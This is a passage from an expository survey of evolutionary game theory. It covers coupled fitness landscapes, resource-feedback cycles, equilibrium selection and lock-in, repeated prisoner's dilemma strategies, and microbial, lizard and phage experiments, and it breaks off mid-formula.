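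Extinction can be sudden. In these models, it often happens at a tipping point, where the species no longer has a population size it can sustain and its numbers collapse. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes another route, in which a predator's adaptation lets another species invade, and the invasion leads to the predator's extinction. Evolution in one species can also drive a different one extinct. In *Coevolution of the reckless prey and the patient predator* (2021), the predator dies out because the prey evolves, and this is more likely the faster the prey evolves.

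Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) found a case in which selection steadily maximises a fixed quantity and still drives the population extinct, although many theorists had assumed that evolutionary suicide requires frequency dependence. Nearly all of this work is mathematical, and few biologists have looked for evolutionary suicide in living populations.

### Coupled landscapes

When several species interact, a change in one can reshape the fitness landscape of another. *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos* (Kauffman and Johnsen, 1991) gives the example of a frog that evolves a sticky tongue, which makes slippery feet useful to the fly. In the paper's model, each species has N traits, each present or absent. A trait's contribution to fitness depends on its own state, on the states of K other traits in the same species and on those of C traits in each species it interacts with. (K is now a number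 of traits and is unrelated to food supply.) For every combination of these states, the computer draws the contribution at random between 0 and 1, and a species' fitness is the average of its traits' contributions.

K determines how rugged the landscape is. It has a single peak at K = 0, and as K grows the peaks become more numerous, steeper and lower. C determines how much the landscape deforms when another species changes a trait. The species take turns, each trying one random mutation and keeping it if it raises that species' fitness. The system is at rest when no species can gain by changing one trait.

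Two species usually settled quickly if K was greater than C, but took a very long time if K was smaller. For S species that all interact, Kauffman and Johnsen suggest K > S × C as a rough condition for settling quickly. In one set of runs with N = 24, K = 10 and C = 2, four species settled within 2,000 generations, while eight and sixteen species were still changing after 8,000. With sixteen species, average fitness hovered slightly above 0.5, the level expected without selection, and sometimes fell below 0.4. The species kept adapting but hardly improved, an extreme form of Red Queen dynamics.

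Ruggedness probably helps because a species displaced from one peak soon finds another, so it makes fewer moves and disturbs its neighbours less. But those peaks are lower. On a grid of 25 species that each interacted only with their neighbours, average fitness was highest when K was between 8 and 10, near the value at which whole grids began to come to rest. Kauffman and Johnsen suggest that selection might bring ecosystems to this boundary, which they call the edge of chaos.

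That suggestion depends on landscapes drawn at random. The model leaves out conflicts of interest, such as that between a frog trying to catch a fly and the fly trying to escape. It also assumes that mutations are rare enough for a whole species to move at once. When Kauffman and Johnsen let several traits change together, fewer positions counted as peaks and pairs of species were less likely to reach equilibrium. So a system that is at equilibrium when only small changes are possible may be far from it when larger changes are allowed.

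### Resources that agents deplete

Agents can also affect each other through something they share, such as a pasture. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, let a number n describe its state, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). In their first example, the payoffs on a full pasture are those of the prisoner's dilemma above, with 5, 3, 1 and 0. On a depleted pasture the two rows of the table change places, so cooperation pays better whatever the other agent does. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average. Cooperators restore the pasture θ times as fast as defectors degrade it. With x as the share of cooperators,

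dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = ε n(1 − n)[(1 + θ)x − 1]

where ε is the speed of the environment relative to the speed of selection. When the pasture is more than half full, defectors spread. Once there are enough of them the pasture declines, and when it is less than half full cooperators spread again and restore it. The population follows a closed loop, as in zero-sum rock–paper–scissors, and here too the loop depends on an exact symmetry. Swapping the rows also means that two cooperators earn 5 each on a depleted pasture and only 3 on a full one, which can't be true of many pastures.

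Weitz and colleagues therefore also studied less symmetrical payoffs. The outcome depends on four incentives, which *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) describes as incentives to lead or to follow a change. The table gives the values of these incentives in two examples from Weitz and colleagues.

| Gain from switching | First example | Second example |
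|---|---|---|
| Lead: defect on a full pasture while others cooperate | 0.5 | 3 |
| Follow: defect on a full pasture after others have | 0.25 | 1 |
| Lead: cooperate on a depleted pasture while others defect | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Follow: cooperate on a depleted pasture after others have | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The system cycles if the product of the two gains from following is larger than the product of the two gains from leading. In the first example, the products are 0.375 and 0.125, so the swings grow and the system spends longer and longer near each extreme. In the second example, they are 1.5 and 2.85, so the system settles at a mix of cooperators and defectors with a partly full pasture.

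Both examples assume that a lone cooperator among defectors benefits from cooperating once the pasture is depleted. If cooperating there benefits an agent only when others also cooperate, everyone ends up defecting on a depleted pasture from almost any starting point. The model also allows a nearly exhausted resource to recover, so cycles that the resource survives in the model could destroy a real one.

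Weitz and colleagues modeled an environment that changes only through what the agents do, and found that its speed did not affect whether the system cycled or settled. Tilman and colleagues showed that this is a special case. When the resource renews itself, like a fish stock, or decays by itself, like a pollutant, they found that lasting cycles occur only if the environment responds slowly enough. For one set of payoffs they simulate, their equations give a threshold of ε ≈ 0.065, so the system settles if a pollutant responds faster than about a fifteenth of the speed of selection.

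A single agent can still treat a slowly changing resource as fixed, but the population overshoots because nearly everyone has switched to the profitable strategy by the time the resource responds.

The simplest model of a fishery never produces cycles, however slowly the fish recover. The gain from fishing harder depends on the stock, not on how many other boats already fish harder, so a boat gains as much by leading as by following. Adding prices that fell as the catch grew did not produce cycles either, because it affected all the boats equally. Cycles appeared when boats became more efficient at whichever method was common, which gave them an extra reward for following.

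These equations describe very large, well-mixed populations. Lin and Weitz (2019) simulated individuals instead and still found oscillations. When the individuals interacted only with others nearby, cooperation spread across space in waves.

### Landscapes that regenerate

Each pasture has one state that everyone shares. Heyde and Mahadevan (2026), in *Self-propelled evolution on regenerating landscapes*, give each trait its own resource, which its carriers use up. Let n be the share of the population with a given trait, u the fitness of that trait and φ the average fitness:

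dn/dt = n(u − φ)

du/dt = −εu(n − φ)

The first line is the replicator equation. The second lowers the fitness of crowded traits and raises the fitness of neglected ones. The rule that average fitness on a fixed landscape rises at a rate equal to the variance is the simplest form of R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Heyde and Mahadevan extend it to

dφ/dt = σ² − εω²

where σ² is the variance in fitness and ω² measures how unevenly the population occupies the landscape. Suppose that 90 per cent of a population has a trait with fitness 0.8 and the rest has one with fitness 0.2. Then σ² is 0.032 and ω² is 0.102, so the average rises if ε is below about 0.32 and falls if it is above. Crowding into the better trait raises the average only as long as the trait stays good.

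With two traits, the shares and fitnesses oscillate indefinitely, and with three they can be chaotic. With a continuous trait, a population can start moving on a completely flat landscape. It depletes the resource where it stands, which creates slopes on both sides, and it splits into two waves that climb away, depleting the resource as they go. Their speed increases roughly with the square root of ε, up to about ε = 0.4. Beyond that, the population flattens its surroundings so quickly that little slope is left to climb. With two continuous traits, a population can travel in loops while climbing all the time.

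The model has no mutation. A population with a bell-shaped spread of traits starts with a tiny share of every possible trait, and the waves move because selection multiplies those shares. In a finite population, most of those traits would have no carriers, so the waves could not advance until mutations produced them. The model also keeps the total fitness of all traits constant, so a population can move resources around the landscape but can't exhaust them.

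### When frequency dependence speeds up adaptation

A moving landscape can also help a population reach a peak that it could not reach on a fixed one. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant treated evolution as a form of learning, in which selection favors organisms that respond well to the challenges of their environment. In this model, there are environments to which no population can adapt in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the size of the problem. One of these is called Parity, because the right response depends on whether a count of certain features is odd or even.

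Kaznatcheev (2020), in *Evolution is exponentially more powerful with frequency-dependent selection*, changed one assumption by letting the mix of challenges an organism meets depend partly on who else is in the population. He proved that populations can then adapt to Parity. Single mutations first take the population to one of a vast number of local peaks. A double mutation followed by a single one then takes it to another peak, and a manageable number of these moves takes it to the highest peak. The frequency dependence can come in short bursts, with a fixed environment in the long run.

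The proof shows that frequency dependence can make an exponential difference, but not that it usually does. It covers one artificial environment and finite populations with only two types at a time, the residents and one mutant. It also relies on double mutations, which adaptive dynamics rules out by assuming small steps.

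## Theory: which equilibrium is reached and when it locks in

Even when a population is certain to settle, where it settles may depend on its starting point as well as the payoffs. In the town with two payment apps, everyone ends up on A if more than a third of the town starts there, and on B if fewer do. Both outcomes are equilibria, because nobody gains by being the only person on the other app. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it, and A's basin covers two thirds of the possible starting shares.

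Games tend to have several equilibria when agents do better by doing what others do, as when they choose a language or which side of the road to drive on. Repetition creates many more, because agents who will meet again can reward or punish each other.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier section ten times, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. It became famous around 1980, when it won a computer tournament organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Here it competes against Always Defect.

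| Total over ten rounds | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always Defect | 14 | 10 |

Two Tit-for-Tat players cooperate throughout. When Tit-for-Tat meets Always Defect, it gets 0 in the first round and the defector gets 5, then both get 1 in each of the other nine rounds.

If a share x of the population plays Tit-for-Tat and the rest play Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat earns 9 + 21x on average and Always Defect earns 10 + 4x. Tit-for-Tat spreads if x is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent. A single Tit-for-Tat player in a large population of defectors earns 9 against their 10 and dies out, but a group that passes the threshold takes over. With n rounds the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), which is about half a per cent for a hundred rounds. Tit-for-Tat players can also spread while very rare if more than one in 21 of their encounters is with each other,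 because they then earn more than the defectors' 10.

The table leaves out a strategy that undermines this result. An agent who plays Tit-for-Tat for nine rounds and then defects gets 32 against a Tit-for-Tat player, who has no chance to retaliate. Once everyone defects in the tenth round, the ninth is in effect the last, so agents defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains that cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the agents don't know when the game will end. If there is a 9 in 10 chance of another round after each one, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and the expected totals are the same as those in the table.

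If the agents don't know when the game will end, and the chance of another round is high enough, the game has infinitely many equilibria. These include every feasible division of the payoffs that gives both agents more than mutual defection would, a result called the folk theorem. Firms that compete on price month after month are in a similar position, where charging a high price corresponds to cooperating.

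### Rare mistakes

The stag hunt is the usual example of a choice between a good equilibrium and a safe one. Suppose 20 players each hunt once with each of the other 19. A player who hunts stag gets 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the partner does. Everyone hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone hunting hare. The stag equilibrium gives each player more, but hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either, since hare yields 3 and stag yields 2 on average. Game theorists therefore call hare risk-dominant.

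Stag pays better only for a player with at least 15 stag hunters among the 19 partners. Without mistakes, the population would stay for ever at whichever equilibrium it reached first. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied what happens when agents keep choosing the wrong strategy now and then. In the stag hunt, it takes about 5 simultaneous mistakes to leave all-stag, because the remaining stag hunters then have only 14 suitable partners each and earn 2.95. It takes about 15 to leave all-hare. (At exactly 5 or 15, the outcome depends on who reconsiders first.)

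If each player makes a mistake one time in 100, at least five of the twenty will make one in the same period about once every 730,000 periods, and at least fifteen will about once every 7 × 10²⁵. The population therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare, although everyone would be better off hunting stag. Halving the error rate makes the ratio between these two waiting times about a thousand times greater. All-hare is stochastically stable, which means that the population still spends nearly all its time there as mistakes become very rare. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) describes a model by the economist Peyton Young in which agents respond to a small sample of past play. The risk-dominant equilibrium is also selected in that model.

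### Waiting times

Stochastic stability describes the very long run, which may be too long to matter. In a population of 200, leaving all-stag takes 50 simultaneous mistakes instead of 5. At the same error rate, the chance of that in any one period is about 1 in 10⁵³. Even if a period lasted only a second, the expected wait would be far longer than the roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds since the Big Bang. Rarer mistakes make the long-run prediction sharper but lengthen the wait. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines the outcome in large populations where anyone may meet anyone.

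The wait can be far shorter if agents interact only with their neighbours. If the 200 hunters stand in a circle and each hunts only with the person on either side, a stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour averages 2 and so switches to hare. When two neighbours switch to hare by mistake, each now has a hare-hunting neighbour, so both keep hunting hare. The people on either side of them soon switch too, and the change spreads round the circle. At an error rate of 1 in 100, some neighbouring pair will make this mistake together about once every 50 periods.

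Stag hunting cannot spread in this way, because a stag hunter at the edge of a group has a neighbour who hunts hare, and so switches to hare. According to a formula in Weidenholzer's survey, it takes at least 100 mistakes for the population on this circle to leave the equilibrium where everyone hunts hare. Local interaction therefore removes lock-in at the better equilibrium but leaves the population locked in at the worse one.

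Change can be slow even when each player has few neighbours. *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (2008) finds that neither the number of neighbours nor the number of links is the key property of a network. According to *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021), the wait for change on networks with random links can grow exponentially with the number of players. On a circle, members of a small group can get enough support from each other, whereas on a random network most of the group's links lead outside it. The network may affect only the speed of change, since *Fuzzy Conventions* (2021) cites a proof that the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable on any network.

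### How much depends on the mistakes

The prediction that everyone ends up hunting hare assumes that mistakes are equally likely everywhere. The economists James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that the prediction can fail if people experiment less when they are content. In Weidenholzer's example with 101 agents, it takes 40 mistakes to leave the better equilibrium and 60 to leave the safe one. If the probability of a mistake is ε at the safe equilibrium but ε² at the better one, those 40 mistakes are as unlikely as 80 at the ordinary rate, so the better equilibrium is selected. Doubling the mistake rate at the safe equilibrium wouldn't be enough, although Weidenholzer describes the discontented agents as making mistakes "twice as often". If ε is 1 in 100, contented agents err once in 10,000 times, a hundred times less often than discontented ones.

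A strategy that nobody would deliberately choose can also affect which equilibrium is reached. Suppose a third strategy is worse than the other two against every opponent, but anyone who meets it loses W if they play the better strategy and 2W if they play the safe one. If W is large enough, a single person who adopts the third strategy by mistake makes the safe strategy a bad choice for everyone else, and the population moves to the better equilibrium. In Weidenholzer's example, W must exceed about 300 in a population of 101, even though the safe equilibrium gives a payoff of only 3.

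More realistically, the outcome also depends on how agents adapt. The hunters above choose the best reply to what the others are doing. Suppose instead that they hunt in random pairs and copy whichever strategy earned more on average in the last round. If two hunters in an all-hare population go after stag by mistake and happen to meet, they both earn 4, and everyone else copies them. Leaving all-stag still takes five mistakes, so the better equilibrium is now easier to reach. Agents who can move may also escape the worse equilibrium by leaving places where people hunt hare and gathering where people hunt stag. Predicting which equilibrium a real population will favour therefore requires knowing how its members learn and whether they can choose their partners.

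### Neutral drift

A population can sometimes leave an equilibrium without simultaneous mistakes. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no deterministic strategy can be an ESS in that game. This is because another strategy can get the same payoff and spread by drift, as Mice could in a population of Retaliators.

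Always Cooperate and Tit-for-Tat each earn 30 against themselves and against each other. Selection therefore favors neither, and their shares change by chance, a process called neutral drift. Always Defect earns only 14 from Tit-for-Tat but 50 from Always Cooperate, so it can start to spread once Always Cooperate has drifted above 4/9 of the population.

Cooperation often survives such an invasion. Defectors hurt Always Cooperate more than they hurt Tit-for-Tat, so the players they can exploit tend to become scarce, and they then face mostly reciprocators. Under the replicator equation with these payoffs, a few defectors take over permanently only if Tit-for-Tat's share has already fallen below 1/9. If its share is between 1/9 and 5/9, defection spreads at first and then dies out, leaving Tit-for-Tat more common than before. Frequent small outbreaks of defection therefore protect a cooperative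 population, which becomes vulnerable after a long period without them.

Drift can also lead a population out of defection. García and van Veelen give the example of suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects first and copies afterwards. Among defectors it behaves just as they do, so its share can drift upwards. A strategy that cooperates twice before it starts copying can get suspicious players to cooperate, though it gains nothing from cooperating with players who always defect. With the payoffs used here, this strategy can invade once about 10 per cent of the population plays suspicious Tit-for-Tat.

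García and van Veelen proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) that such a path leads out of every equilibrium of the repeated dilemma if the game is likely enough to continue. They also simulated populations of small programs that could mutate into any strategy in a very broad class. These populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. In populations of more than 500, over 80 per cent of the moves away from an equilibrium began with a neutral mutant, and with 1,000 programs all of them did. García and van Veelen infer that cleverer strategies would not end the cycle, and that the supply of mutations has more influence on the level of cooperation.

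That conclusion depends on agents carrying out their strategies perfectly. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that when there is always some chance of error, a strategy can be an ESS if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Two strategies that behave alike while everyone cooperates may respond differently to an accidental defection, so errors break the payoff ties that allow drift. Errors can therefore help keep a population at an equilibrium, whereas in the stag hunt they moved it out of one. Always Defect meets the best-reply condition, but Tit-for-Tat does not, because one accidental defection sets off alternating retaliation that either player would do better to end by cooperating.

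In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every kind.

### Extortion

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found that one player in a very long repeated dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that the player needs to remember only the last round. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the following rule gives the player who uses it three times the opponent's gain over mutual defection:

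| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The strategy works because it ties the extortioner's chance of cooperating to both players' payoffs. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the four chances differ from the extortioner's previous move by −4/26, −13/26, +7/26 and 0. If a player's gain is their payoff minus 1, the extortioner's gain minus three times the opponent's is −4, −13, +7 and 0 in the same four cases, which is 26 times each change. Over a long game the changes must average to zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. So the extortioner's average gain is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

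If the opponent refuses to cooperate, both players get 1 per round. If the opponent always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73. An opponent that adjusts its play to earn more therefore raises the extortioner's payoff too.

Selection in a population works against extortion because extortioners do badly against each other. When two meet, each would have to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything over mutual defection. A population of extortioners therefore earns 1 per round, and a newcomer who always cooperates earns almost twice as much. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, found that extortion can help cooperation to get started but is never the final outcome of evolution. In this example, extortioners do exactly as well as defectors in a population of defectors,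 so they can become more common by chance. Unconditional cooperators can spread once extortioners make up about 52 per cent of the population.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified a generous counterpart to extortion that does much better in evolving populations. A generous player forgives opponents who defect, and when the two players earn less than they would from mutual cooperation, it bears the larger share of the loss. Two generous players each get the full mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 per round. A generous player never beats its opponent in a single match, but it does well where most opponents are generous too. *The Art of War*, a paper on strategies with longer memories, cites one exception to the failure of extortion. Press–Dyson strategies can succeed if they identify their opponents, because an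 extortioner could then cooperate with other extortioners and exploit only the rest.

### Increasing returns and the keyboard

Growing markets can lock in an outcome without any mutation or drift. In the 1980s the economist Brian Arthur studied products with increasing returns, which become more valuable to each buyer as more people adopt them. Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, to choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A by 20 and half prefer B by 10, and each purchase adds 1 to the chosen technology's value for later buyers.

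At first all buyers choose their favourite, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random. If A ever leads by 11, even those who prefer B buy A. If B leads by 21, even those who prefer A buy B. After that the lead can only grow. By the standard formulas for a random walk, A wins 66 per cent of the time (21/32), and lock-in takes 231 buyers on average. B wins the other 34 per cent, although later buyers would be better off by 5 on average if A had won. No buyer makes a mistake, and the result could have changed if a few early buyers had arrived in a different order.

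The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known real example in 1985, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which its greater speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work, but Dvorak's layout never caught on. Mailath and colleagues also used QWERTY to illustrate how long a population may wait for enough people to switch at once.

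*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, disputed the QWERTY example. They pointed out that Dvorak was serving in the Navy as an expert on time-and-motion studies, and that the experiments had not compared like with like. In a 1956 government test, typists took more than 25 days to regain their old speed on Dvorak's layout, and then improved less with further practice than a group that had stayed with QWERTY. Later studies put Dvorak's advantage at a few per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis argued more generally that if a switch would bring large gains, someone can usually profit by organising it, for example by paying for the retraining.

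Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on the keyboard. A layout that is only slightly worse, if it is worse at all, can survive because learning another one is not worth the effort. Today a typist can change a computer's keyboard layout in its settings without waiting for anyone else, and few do. This suggests that the effort of retraining, which each person must make alone, explains the layout's survival better than lock-in does. But the weakness of this example doesn't refute Arthur's model, which shows how an inferior technology can win, not how often one does. The profit motive also can't always be relied on to dislodge an inferior technology, because the gains from a switch may be spread over millions of people whom no organiser can charge.

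### Groups and new rules

A Nash equilibrium rules out gains from one agent switching alone, but not from a group switching together. When everyone hunts hare, a lone player who switches to stag gets 0, so all-hare is stable against single switches. But if all 20 players agree to hunt stag, each gets 4 and none wants to break the agreement. Sweden made this kind of change in 1967, when the whole country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on the same day. All-stag is more stable against group switches, because any group that leaves it for hare earns less. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) argues that standard stochastic stability can give unrealistic answers where groups can act together. The stag hunt is an example, since counting independent mistakes favours all-hare, while allowing agreements favours all-stag.

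In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as in Hawk–Dove, the population has no better equilibrium to move to, so mutual defection is not lock-in and agreement alone doesn't help. To escape mutual defection, the population needs different payoffs or repeated meetings. In the repeated dilemma, a population can drift out of an equilibrium one agent at a time, without any agreement and without many agents deviating at once.

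A change in the rules can remove an equilibrium that no group would want to leave. For example, telling the players of a repeated dilemma which round is last is enough to undermine cooperation. Selection may also change the payoffs. According to Penn Arts & Sciences' *Biologists Find Evolution Favors Strategic Cooperation and Selfishness*, Stewart and Plotkin later found that selfish strategies can do better than generous ones when the available payoffs vary as well.

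Temporary rules can have lasting effects. Suppose someone guarantees 3.5 to any stag hunter whose partner hunts hare. Stag then pays more than hare whatever the others do, so all 20 players end up hunting stag, and from then on nobody collects the guarantee. They keep hunting stag after the guarantee ends because all-stag is still an equilibrium. Likewise, if hare pays 5 for long enough that everyone hunts it, they will go on hunting it after the payoff returns to 3.

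## Experiments and field records from living populations

Biologists have to measure the payoffs that theorists can simply choose in their models, and a population may produce new mutations in the meantime. Microbes are the easiest organisms to study. They can divide several times a day in identical flasks, and many survive freezing, so an experimenter can revive an ancestor years later and test it against its descendants. Field studies usually cover fewer generations and are less controlled, but they can show whether the same patterns occur in the wild.

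### Toxic bacteria

Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make a colicin, a toxin that kills related bacteria, along with a protein that protects them from it. These producers kill sensitive bacteria, but resistant mutants survive because the toxin can't attach to their altered surface proteins. The alteration also makes the mutants absorb nutrients less well, so sensitive bacteria outgrow them. The mutants still outgrow the producers, which carry extra genes and release the toxin only when some of their own cells burst. The three types therefore beat one another in a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

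In 2002 biologists at Stanford and Yale tested whether the three strains could live together. In paired contests in liquid, the resistant strain multiplied 0.59 times as fast as the sensitive strain and 1.91 times as fast as the producer. They then grew all three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations, in three environments. The first was a shaken flask. The second was a series of plates. Each day they pressed the old plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, so every patch of bacteria kept its position. The third also used plates, but they pressed the old plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the patches.

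All three strains stayed abundant on the undisturbed plates, but only the resistant strain remained detectable in the flasks and on the scrambled plates. In the biologists' simulation of a mixed population, the toxin eliminated the sensitive bacteria first, and the resistant ones then outgrew the toxin producers. On an undisturbed plate, a strain that loses ground along one border can gain it along another. Photographs showed resistant patches advancing on producers, and producers advancing on sensitive patches. Sensitive and resistant patches looked alike, so the biologists had to infer that sensitive patches advanced on resistant ones from the fact that the sensitive strain did not keep declining.

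The researchers stopped the experiment after a week because the sensitive bacteria had produced many new resistant mutants. If resistance harmed these mutants less than it harmed the original resistant strain, the payoffs would change. A fixed payoff table described even this simple population well only for a short time.

According to the review *Spatial structure* (2026), the three types also coexist in natural populations of *E. coli*, and producers rarely do well in a mixed environment when they are scarce, because non-producers share the benefit of the killing. In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains of E. coli* (2020), bioengineers gave each of three strains a different toxin against one of the others, and the weakest strain came to dominate. A strain that kills slowly leaves many of its victims alive to kill the strain that would otherwise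 attack it. Such cycles are widespread in microbes but seem rare in animals, according to *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* (2023).

### Throat colours in lizards

Hilbe (2025) opens the lectures *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* with the best-known animal example, the side-blotched lizard. From 1990 to 1995, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively followed these lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in California. Orange-throated males are very aggressive and defend large territories. Blue-throated males defend smaller ones. Yellow-throated males look like females, hold no territory and sneak matings on other males' territories.

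Blue males peaked in frequency in 1991, orange in 1992 and yellow in 1993–94, and blue males were common again by 1995. Sinervo and Lively mapped where each lizard lived and counted the females within each male's range, counting a female fractionally when several males' ranges overlapped hers. In 1992, each orange neighbour reduced the number of females to which a blue male had exclusive access by 0.11 on average, and increased the number for a yellow male by 0.23. Blue males gained a share of 0.25 females for each yellow neighbour.

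These neighbour effects are better evidence for frequency-dependent selection than the cycle is. The lizards mature in a year, so the record covers about five generations and one cycle, which something other than the males' rivalry could have produced. The neighbour effects were in the direction that rock–paper–scissors requires, though they varied from year to year.

Sinervo and Lively estimated that throat colour was almost entirely inherited, and biologists later attributed the three colours to three variants of one gene. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two variants, one for orange and one for blue. Yellow males appear to share the genetic background of blue males but develop differently. If so, a rise in yellow males doesn't necessarily mean that yellow fathers left more offspring, and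 the replicator equation for three inherited strategies doesn't quite fit. In simulations by Corl and colleagues, the colours persisted more easily with two variants and flexible development than with three variants.

A long-lasting balance can also end when a new type appears. European wall lizards had three colour types for about a million years. Uller and colleagues (2026) found that a recently evolved white-throated type has disrupted that balance (*Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism in wall lizards*).

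### Fixed and evolving hosts

The clearest comparison of a fixed with a changing environment comes from phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010) put identical phages and identical *Pseudomonas fluorescens* bacteria into twelve flasks. Every two days, for twelve transfers, they moved 1 per cent of the phages to a fresh flask. In six lines they transferred the bacteria too, so both could evolve. In the other six, they killed the bacteria with chloroform at each transfer and gave the phages new bacteria from the original stock.

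| Phages at the end of the experiment | Host held fixed | Host free to evolve |
|---|---|---|
| Average genetic distance from the ancestor | 11.1 | 22.7 |
| Average number of mutated sites | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Share of genetic variation found between lines | 6% | 45% |

The phages evolved about twice as far when their bacterial hosts could evolve in response as when the hosts were kept fixed. The extra change was concentrated in four genes that phages probably use to attach to bacteria, while most other genes changed about equally in both groups. Phage numbers were also similar. A higher mutation rate or a smaller population would have affected the whole genome, so selection by the evolving hosts is the better explanation. Phages from the fixed-host lines could not infect any of the bacteria that had evolved alongside phages.

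The variation between lines matters more for prediction. With a fixed host, the lines mostly evolved in parallel, as expected of populations adapting to the same conditions. With evolving hosts, lines that had started out identical diverged, and their phages could infect different sets of bacteria. Observing one line would therefore have allowed fairly good predictions about the others only when the host was fixed.

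*Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ and Escherichia coli* reports a similar result for another pair. The phage evolved 3.4 times as fast with an evolving host as with a fixed one, and its evolution on the fixed host seemed to slow after the 94th generation. The review *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* attributes such slowing to a population approaching a fixed fitness peak.

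But sometimes one side stops adapting. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes in microbial communities* reports that in early experiments with *E. coli*, the contest ended after 0.5 to 1.5 cycles of resistance and counter-adaptation. The bacteria altered or lost the surface molecule that the phage attached to, and the phage had no mutation that could overcome the change. But *Molecular evidence of parallel evolution in a cyanophage* recounts that biologists have followed the contest in *P. fluorescens* for about 400 bacterial generations. Red Queen dynamics therefore require both sides to have a continuing supply of useful mutations, which depends on the species.

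### Past, present and future rivals

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot keep either a host or its parasite from evolving. If a parasite infects 65 per cent of its hosts now and infected 65 per cent ten years ago, neither may have changed, or both may have changed in ways that offset each other. A time-shift experiment can distinguish these cases by exposing hosts from one date to parasites from an earlier date, the same date and a later one.

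Gandon, Buckling and colleagues explain in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* how the results can identify the kind of contest. In an arms race, both sides accumulate improvements, so parasites from a host's future infect it better than contemporary parasites do, and parasites from its past infect it less well. Experiments with *P. fluorescens* and its phage fit this pattern. In fluctuating selection, each parasite type is suited to certain hosts, and rare host types do well because few parasites match them. When the common host type changes, parasites suited to the old one lose their advantage, and neither side gets better overall.

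In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues studied a wild population of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and one of its bacterial parasites, both of which leave dormant stages in mud. They took two sediment cores from a Belgian pond and cut them into two-centimetre layers, each covering two to four years, with the oldest up to 39 years old. They hatched the water fleas, revived the parasites, and exposed the fleas from each layer to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

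On average, parasites from the same period as the water fleas infected 65 per cent of them, compared with 55 per cent for past parasites and 57 per cent for future ones. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons, and better than future ones in 11. The pattern suggests fluctuating selection, but the overall effect was only just statistically significant. It came mainly from the core with three parasite samples per layer. The other core, with one sample per layer, did not show the effect on its own.

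The result also depends on the time between samples. In the simplest model used by Gandon and colleagues, the shares of two host types and two parasite types rise and fall in regular cycles of length T. When the parasites come from a time D later than the hosts, their average success is

1/2 + a × cos(C − 2πD/T)

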